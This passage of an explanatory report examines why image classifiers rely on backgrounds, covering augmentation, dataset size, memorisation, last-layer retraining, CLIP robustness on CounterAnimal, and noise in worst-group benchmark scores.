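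If flips raise the dog's reliability to 80%, its weight becomes 1.39. The dog then outweighs the lawn, whose weight hasn't changed, so replacing the lawn no longer changes the predicted label. If the lawn matched the true label in 85% of pictures, its weight would be 1.73 and it would still outweigh the dog. Flips are therefore most likely to help when the link between background and class is moderate.

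Geometric augmentation may also help by reducing memorisation, as in Gao and colleagues' simulation with 5,000 examples. A network that sees a pug and its red cushion at many angles and positions has to learn more to memorise that picture. But augmentation wouldn't remove a correlation between pugs and sofas across the whole dataset.

Random crops, which developers often combine with flips, change how much background is visible. If a bird fills a quarter of a picture, a crop that keeps the whole bird and 70% of the picture's area raises the bird's share to 36%. Some crops remove an object at the edge, such as a boat, which gives the network examples of the bird without it. But nearly any crop of a gull on open water still shows water.

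### How augmentation could make things worse

**Crops that lose the object.** ImageNet training commonly uses crops as small as 8% of the picture's area. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a square crop of that size is 63 pixels wide. If a bird fills a central square 56 pixels wide, such a crop overlaps the bird's range in each direction with a probability of about 74%, so it misses the bird completely in

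1 − 0.74² ≈ 0.45

or 45% of draws. The crop still has the label "gull", and the network can use only the background to predict it. Training on such crops directly rewards it for associating water with gulls.

Milder crops are safer, but only for central objects. A square crop covering 70% of the image always contains the whole of a centered bird, but if the same bird is in a corner, the crop includes on average only 45% of the square around it.

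Random erasing, which covers a rectangle of the picture with grey, carries a similar risk. It lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues. They suggest that the grey block can easily cover a small bird but rarely the whole scene, which encourages the network to learn the scene. As evidence, they report that features learned with random erasing predicted the scene type with a worst-group accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 91.4% without augmentation. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

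Rotating a square picture leaves empty triangles in the corners of the frame, which many programs fill with black. The triangles cover about 12% of the frame after a rotation of 20 degrees and 17% after 40 degrees. If every class is rotated equally often, they don't help predict the label. But if a developer has few pictures of one breed and adds rotated copies of that breed alone, the black corners become a synthetic mark that predicts the breed.

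Rotating a picture leaves empty triangles at its corners. Filling them with a mirror image of the picture avoids black corners, but it usually adds more background and can repeat part of the animal. Enlarging the rotated picture until the triangles disappear cuts off its edges, which may include part of the animal.

Flips and rotations can make useful features of the object unreliable when orientation helps distinguish the classes. Some snail species have shells that coil to the left and others to the right, so a flipped photograph can show the coil of the wrong species. Nuthatches often climb down tree trunks head first, whereas treecreepers climb upwards. Turning pictures upside down would remove that clue, though a rotation of 20 degrees would not. When augmentation leaves the network with less evidence from the object, it may rely more on the background.

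This kind of harm may not show up in average accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues cite earlier work on ImageNet in which the augmentation that gave the best average accuracy could give poor accuracy on the worst class. A developer who uses flips to train a bird or snail classifier should therefore compare accuracy for each species as well as overall.

### The missing comparison

A literature search found no study that tests rotation, shifts and flips separately on a small fine-grained dataset and then swaps the natural backgrounds. Among the closest studies, Valev and colleagues separated flips from rotation but didn't change the backgrounds, while Gao and colleagues tested new backgrounds but combined geometric changes with others. Aniraj and colleagues tested CUB networks on new scenes, but trained all of them with RandAugment.

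Their data would suit the missing experiment. An experimenter could train five copies of the same network on the original CUB photographs, one each with no augmentation, flips only, shifts only, rotations only, and all three. Each copy would classify the 5,794 test birds twice, once on a background from the same species and once on a random one, as in the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand tests. A smaller accuracy gap between the two tests would be evidence of less reliance on the background, provided accuracy on random backgrounds had not fallen.

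The test set is large enough to detect a modest effect. If swapping the background switches 20% of predictions between right and wrong, the gap has a standard deviation of at most √(0.20/5,794), or about 0.6 percentage points. If two networks' results are treated as independent, the difference between their gaps has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a 2-point reduction would probably stand out if it held up over several training runs.

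## Does a larger dataset reduce background reliance?

Flipping a photograph keeps its background, but a new photograph usually has a different one. Collecting more photographs could therefore reduce background reliance in ways that augmentation can't, depending on which photographs the developer adds.

A training set might contain 100 pictures of gulls, 95 of them over water. Collecting another 100 at the same places would leave the share over water at about 95%. Adding 90 pictures of gulls on land instead would reduce it to half. The developer could also add other species or start from a network pretrained on another dataset. The table shows how each change should affect chance associations and systematic ones, such as the link between gulls and water.

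| Change | Chance associations | Systematic associations |
|---|---|---|
| More pictures from the same source | Shrink in proportion to 1/√n | Stay as strong and become more consistent |
| More pictures that break the association | Shrink if the new backgrounds vary | Become weaker |
| More classes | Can arise in more pairs of classes | Become weaker if the new classes share the old backgrounds |
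| Pretraining on another collection | Stay the same in the small dataset | Stay the same in the small dataset, and the other collection may add its own |

More pictures also help a network to recognise the gulls themselves, so the background can lose influence even if the association stays the same. But a developer who looks only at ordinary test scores has no reason to remove that influence completely, because some reliance on the background can improve the score. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its error on data like the training data.

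### More pictures from the same source

ImageNet-9 has 5,045 training pictures in each of its nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues also assembled IN-9L, a set about four times as large, from the same ImageNet classes. The table compares four ResNet-50 networks, each trained on a different set: ImageNet-9, IN-9L, ImageNet-9 objects pasted onto random backgrounds, and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In the background-only pictures, a strip of the surrounding scene replaces the object. The gap is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

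| Training pictures | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 | 40.5 |
| IN-9L, four times as many | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| ImageNet-9 objects on random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | −0.2 | 14.6 |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

With four times as many training images, the gap fell by about six points. The network mainly got better at recognising objects, which raised its accuracy on random backgrounds by 22 points. It didn't learn to ignore the background, since its accuracy on backgrounds alone rose slightly.

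A separate experiment by Xiao and colleagues found almost no benefit from a larger dataset. They trained networks on sets from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9. Accuracy improved with size on every version of the test, but the gap hardly changed. This experiment used a different selection of ImageNet classes. It also used a learning rate ten times smaller, because training on the smallest sets would not otherwise converge. Either difference might explain why the two results disagree.

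Even the smallest of these sets has about 1,260 pictures per class, roughly 40 times as many as CUB. In the earlier fence calculation, the chance difference between two classes of that size has a standard deviation below 0.02. The experiments therefore mostly measure systematic associations, which more pictures from the same source shouldn't weaken. They can't show whether going from 30 pictures per class to 300 would help.

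Backgrounds in ImageNet-9 are strongly and systematically associated with classes. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone labelled 42% to 49% of the original pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For about 35% of the pictures, the network trained on ImageNet-9 was right on the original but wrong when the object had a random background, though some of these errors came from faults in pasting the object. For only about 3%, the original background misled the network about an object it could otherwise classify.

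They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found one that made a network output the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because they tried many backgrounds on each object. If each background had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, about 200 attempts per object would be enough to reach it.

### Finer classes

Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of the number of classes separately by giving the same pictures finer labels. The gap fell from about 15.6 points with 9 broad classes to 13.3 with 144 narrower ones, but accuracy on the original pictures also fell.

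A larger dataset could plausibly reduce background reliance if, for example, it shows several dog breeds on the same lawns. The lawn then helps the network recognize a dog but not its breed, so the network has to learn more about the animal.

Similar classes may still encourage background shortcuts, because the test swaps backgrounds between broad classes, such as dogs and fish. A network that used sofas to tell pugs from Pekingese would still label both as dogs, so confusing the two breeds would not affect the gap. The result is therefore weak evidence about background reliance within a dataset made up only of dogs.

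### Pictures that break the association

The network trained on random backgrounds saw no more images than the one trained on ImageNet-9, yet its gap was almost zero. On Mixed-Next, where every background comes from the wrong class, it scored 71.1%, against 48.8% for the ImageNet-9 network. The mix of backgrounds therefore mattered much more than the number of images.

The classifier trained on cut-outs was 12.7 percentage points less accurate on original pictures. Some of that loss comes from no longer using the background, which is a useful clue, and some probably comes from training only on cut-outs with rough edges.

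Experiments on Waterbirds with different proportions of exceptions gave a similar result. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on three versions of the dataset. Accuracy in the worst group was 38.4% when the bird and background matched in every training picture, 73.8% when they matched in 95% of pictures, and 91.9% when they matched in half. The first 5% of exceptions therefore raised worst-group accuracy by 35 points, while increasing exceptions from 5% to 50% added another 18.

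### How a large network can memorise the exceptions

Training pictures with unusual backgrounds for their class do less to reduce background reliance if the network can memorise them individually. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) examined how this depends on model size. An overparameterized model has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit every training picture.

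Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures, and the bird's visible features identify its type in 85% of the pictures in each group. A network can use either the scene or the bird as its general rule, and must memorise every picture that the rule misclassifies. The last column shows results for a smaller dataset with only 25 of the pictures from each group.

| | All pictures | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|
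| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 25 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 25 |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 25 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 25 |
| Pictures to memorise when using the scene | 50 | 50 |
| Pictures to memorise when using the bird | 150 | 15 |

If training favours the solution that requires the least memorising, the network uses the scene when trained on all 1,000 pictures and the bird when trained on only 100. With ten times as many pictures in the original proportions, the network would have to memorise 500 pictures if it used the scene and 1,500 if it used the bird, so it would still use the scene.

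The usual remedy is to keep all the pictures and give the rare groups more weight. Each exception here would count 19 times, because 475/25 = 19. A small model that can't memorise the exceptions would then make errors with a total weight of 950 if it used the scene and 285 if it used the bird, so it uses the bird. A large model can memorise the 50 exceptions and reduce their error almost to zero, so the extra weight changes little.

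Sagawa and colleagues make this precise for a linear classifier with many noise features, which it can use to memorise individual examples. Training leads to the smallest weights that fit the data, as in the cow and camel example. Under their assumptions, the sum of squared weights is

using the scene: at most a + b × number of exceptions

using the bird: at least c × total number of pictures

where a, b and c don't depend on the number of pictures. When exceptions are rare enough, the scene needs smaller weights. The theorem requires at least 100 exceptions and no more than one exception in 2,001 pictures, which means a dataset of more than 200,000. That is far more extreme than Waterbirds. However, simulations with 3,000 examples and 10% exceptions showed the same pattern: the best small model made errors on 28.5% of the worst group, compared with about 55% for very large ones. With equal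 groups, the large models did better.

On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed features from a pretrained ResNet-18 and gave extra weight to the rare groups. Worst-group error was 26.6% for a model with 90 random combinations of those features, but at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image. The larger models still had lower average error. Without the extra weight, models of every size did poorly in the worst group.

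Sagawa and colleagues discarded most of the Waterbirds pictures from the common groups, keeping less than 5% of the training set, or about 56 pictures from each of the four groups. This reversed the effect of model size, and larger models did better both on average and in the worst group. On photographs of faces, where hair colour was associated with gender, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained on all the data with extra weight for rare groups.

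Discarding pictures is less practical for a dataset with 30 pictures per species. If only one or two show an unusual scene, keeping equal numbers with usual and unusual scenes would leave two to four pictures of the species. Adding exceptions keeps all the original pictures, so it is better when a developer can find them. In the example with 1,000 pictures, after adding 118 exceptions the network would have to memorise fewer pictures when using the bird than when using the scene. Better object features would also help. If the network could identify the type from the bird in 96% of pictures instead of 85%, it would have to memorise only 40 pictures when using the bird, compared with 50 when using the scene.

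### Retraining only the last layer

Izmailov and colleagues took their last-layer retraining method from Kirichenko and colleagues, who also tested the three Waterbirds networks described above on birds against a plain grey background. All three scored about 94% in the worst group, including the network trained on pictures with no exceptions, which had scored only 38.4% when the birds appeared on real scenes.

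Suppose the bird feature has a value of +1, which favors "waterbird", and the land background feature has a value of −1, which favors "landbird". With last-layer weights of 1 for the bird and 1.5 for the background, the total is −0.5 and the network outputs "landbird". With the same features but weights of 1.5 and 0.2, the total is +1.3 and the network outputs "waterbird".

Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9% by retraining the last layer on balanced validation images. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background had been a useful clue for most images under that weighting.

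Kirichenko and colleagues trained the new layer on a balanced set that was small compared with the number of features, which is 2,048 for a ResNet-50. They added a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero so that the layer could learn from so few pictures.

Another method in their comparison fine-tuned a whole network on equal-sized groups from the training set, about 224 pictures in total. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training on all 4,795 training pictures. But these methods also used validation pictures with known backgrounds to choose their settings, so a developer would need more than 224 labelled pictures.

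Kirichenko and colleagues got worse results when they trained the new layer on pictures the network had already been trained on. A likely reason is that the network has memorised the exceptions among those pictures, so its features fit them in ways that don't carry over to new birds.

They also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on "mixed" pictures, which show ImageNet-9 objects on random backgrounds. This improved accuracy on pictures with random or black backgrounds and on paintings. Training on equal numbers of original and mixed pictures preserved most of the accuracy on the originals. They tried different numbers of mixed pictures, up to 45,000, but give the accuracies only in graphs.

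These results suggest that much background reliance comes from how a network weights its features. They don't show that a small dataset was enough to teach those features, because the Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Waterbirds also has only two classes, and telling gulls from sparrows takes much less detail than telling one sparrow species from another. A new last layer for 200 species would have to learn 200 sets of weights, and training it would require pictures of every species on varied backgrounds.

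### Pretraining on another collection

Developers who have only 30 pictures per class usually start from a pretrained network. Pretraining gives the network better object features, which reduces its need for other clues such as the background. In the table for ImageNet-9, the network trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of 6.0 points, compared with 14.3 for the one trained on IN-9L. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain the difference by the number of pictures or by finer labels. One possibility is that ImageNet's other classes share the same scenes, so a network that also has to recognise boats, for example, can't identify a fish from the water alone.

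OpenAI's CLIP method uses a much larger collection of pictures and captions from the web. It trains one network on the pictures and another on the captions, so that matching pairs get similar outputs. It can then classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a flamingo".

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset of photographs from the nature website iNaturalist for testing such networks. It covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs with backgrounds on which CLIP does well and 5,926 with backgrounds on which it does badly. One CLIP network recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. The table gives accuracy in percent for a smaller and a larger vision transformer pretrained on different datasets.

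| Pretraining set | ViT-B/16, easy | Hard | Drop | ViT-L/14, easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| LAION2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's own data | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| DataComp1B, filtered | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| DFN2B, filtered | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 |

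The drop was only one or two points smaller with LAION2B, which has about two billion captioned pictures, than with LAION400M, which has about 400 million. Filtering out poor pictures and captions helped more. With the larger transformer, training on DataComp1B cut the drop to 9.4 points, even though the dataset is about half the size of LAION2B.

An older comparison also shows that more pretraining data doesn't always reduce background reliance. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land in the Waterbirds dataset. CLIP was more sensitive to the background than CLIPpy, a related network trained on 12 million image-text pairs instead of 400 million. The two networks also differ in design, so the amount of data is not the only possible reason.

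Larger CLIP networks did better on CounterAnimal. Among networks trained on LAION2B, the drop in accuracy shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest network. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who enlarged models that had to fit one small, biased training set, whereas Wang and colleagues tested the CLIP networks without further training. The larger CLIP networks also recognised animals better on every background.

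### What CounterAnimal measures

Networks trained only on ImageNet often had smaller drops in accuracy than CLIP networks; ConvNeXt-B, for example, dropped 8.1 points. But Wang and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds for which one CLIP network's accuracy differed most, so the test is harder for CLIP networks by design.

Chance also affects this kind of selection. Each animal has on average 159 easy pictures and 132 hard ones. If the true accuracy were 75% on both, the measured difference would still have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Wang and colleagues kept animals with a difference of more than 5 points, and they compared the best background with the worst, which makes a chance difference more likely. The drops of 15 to 20 points in other CLIP networks are too large to be due to chance alone.

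Backgrounds may not be the whole explanation either. A polar bear on grass may be farther away than one on snow, or photographed from another angle. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) classified CounterAnimal pictures with OCCAM, which uses masks to isolate the object. Isolating it hardly changed the accuracy drops of about 10% and 6% for two strong CLIP networks. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) used heatmaps and object outlines, and attributed the errors mainly to viewpoint, size and confusion between similar classes.

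Both results make CounterAnimal less convincing as a measure of background reliance, although masked pictures look unfamiliar, which could hide some of the benefit of removing the background. Pasting the same animals onto both types of scene would be a cleaner test.

### Pretrained networks after fine-tuning

Pretraining can help but still leave some weaknesses. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP networks resisted spurious visual features better than linear classifiers did, and that larger CLIP networks did best. But CLIP was worse when a picture contained misleading text. A breed name written in the corner of a photograph might affect CLIP more than a lawn in the background does, because CLIP has learned to connect pictures with words.

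Newer systems combine an image network with a language model to answer users' questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA 1.5, with 20 possible answers per picture. The models' accuracy fell by 8 and 10 points from the easy to the hard backgrounds, but it was below 50% even on the easy ones. In 2025, Yang, Lee and colleagues built a test of spurious correlations from mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4o made on questions about pictures. Because they started from known mistakes, GPT-4o's score on the test would not measure how often it makes such mistakes on ordinary pictures.

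Developers who work with similar-looking species usually train a pretrained network further on their own pictures. This can bring back reliance on the background. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the pictures in each class by how strongly they showed spurious features, and tested 89 models. It compared each model's accuracy on pictures without those features to the accuracy predicted from its results on pictures with them. CLIP did well on this measure, but lost much of its advantage when a new final layer was trained on ImageNet labels.

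Different models tended to lose accuracy on the same classes. The correlation between two models' accuracy losses by class was 0.69, averaged over pairs of models. This suggests that the pictures in a class strongly influence whether models rely on its background.

Wang and colleagues also trained CLIP networks on pictures of nine classes, with 80% of the pictures in each class sharing a background colour specific to that class. Neither captions that named only the object nor captions that also named the background made the networks meaningfully more robust to new colours than ordinary labels did. In the masking experiments by Aniraj and colleagues, fine-tuning a pretrained transformer on CUB lowered its accuracy on new scenes, so a developer should test background reliance again after fine-tuning.

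### Small groups make scores noisy

Many of these comparisons depend on accuracy in the worst group, which may contain few pictures. If a network labels 42 of 56 pictures correctly, its accuracy is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 84%. With 600 pictures and the same accuracy, the interval would run from about 71% to 78%.

Choosing the lowest score also makes the result look worse than it is. If a network is truly 75% accurate on each of four groups of 56 pictures, the lowest of the four scores will average about 69%, even though no group is harder than the others.

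The problem is much larger with many classes. CUB has about 29 test pictures for each of its 200 species. If three of each species' pictures show an unusual scene, there are 200 groups of three. A network that is 75% accurate on every group has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three pictures in a group wrong. About three species would score zero by chance, and the probability that at least one does is 96%. Combining the unusual scenes of all species is better, because it gives 600 pictures and a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

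Scores also vary with how the model is trained. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in the paper that introduced the dataset and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' paper, probably because the training settings differed. When a new method beats a score from another paper, the gain may therefore come more from the settings than from the method. Kirichenko and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 2.4 points between their own runs.

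Average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group of images. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test images have helpful backgrounds and 50 have misleading ones. If a larger training set raises accuracy from 80% to 88% on the first group but lowers it from 60% to 40% on the second, average accuracy still rises from 79% to 85.6%.

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on new kinds of data as well, which many researchers take as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining different kinds of test examples can produce this pattern. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* adds that many popular test sets don't include changes that would make a shortcut harmful.

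### Benchmarks that disagree

The best method on one benchmark may do badly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts. Across all methods, results on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

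Bell and colleagues propose three tests of a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different scores. And benchmarks with a similar problem should rank methods similarly. To measure how similar the problems are, they compare an ordinary network with one trained with extra weight on rare groups:

K = log(probability of the worst group's true labels under the reweighted network / probability under the ordinary network)

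A high K means the spurious correlation makes the task much harder. On Waterbirds, K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. This fits the view that networks rely more on the background when the object is harder to recognise.

Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and NICO++ has −0.47, so the spurious correlation is not the main difficulty in NICO++. Rebalancing the groups may therefore correct little there.

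A version of ImageNet-9, which Bell and colleagues identify as the original IN-9L pictures, failed all three tests. The standard deviation of accuracy between its groups was only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds, so there was no clear worst group. Bell and colleagues' criticism concerns using the dataset to rank methods by worst-group accuracy, and doesn't apply directly to the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

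They recommend that developers calculate K for their own dataset and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the nearest K. This gave the best result for five of eight datasets, though often by small margins. To calculate K, a developer needs background labels, and enough exceptions to measure accuracy on them. A small collection of similar species may lack both. None of the benchmarks compared involves distinguishing 100 or more similar breeds or species, so even the nearest one may be a poor guide.
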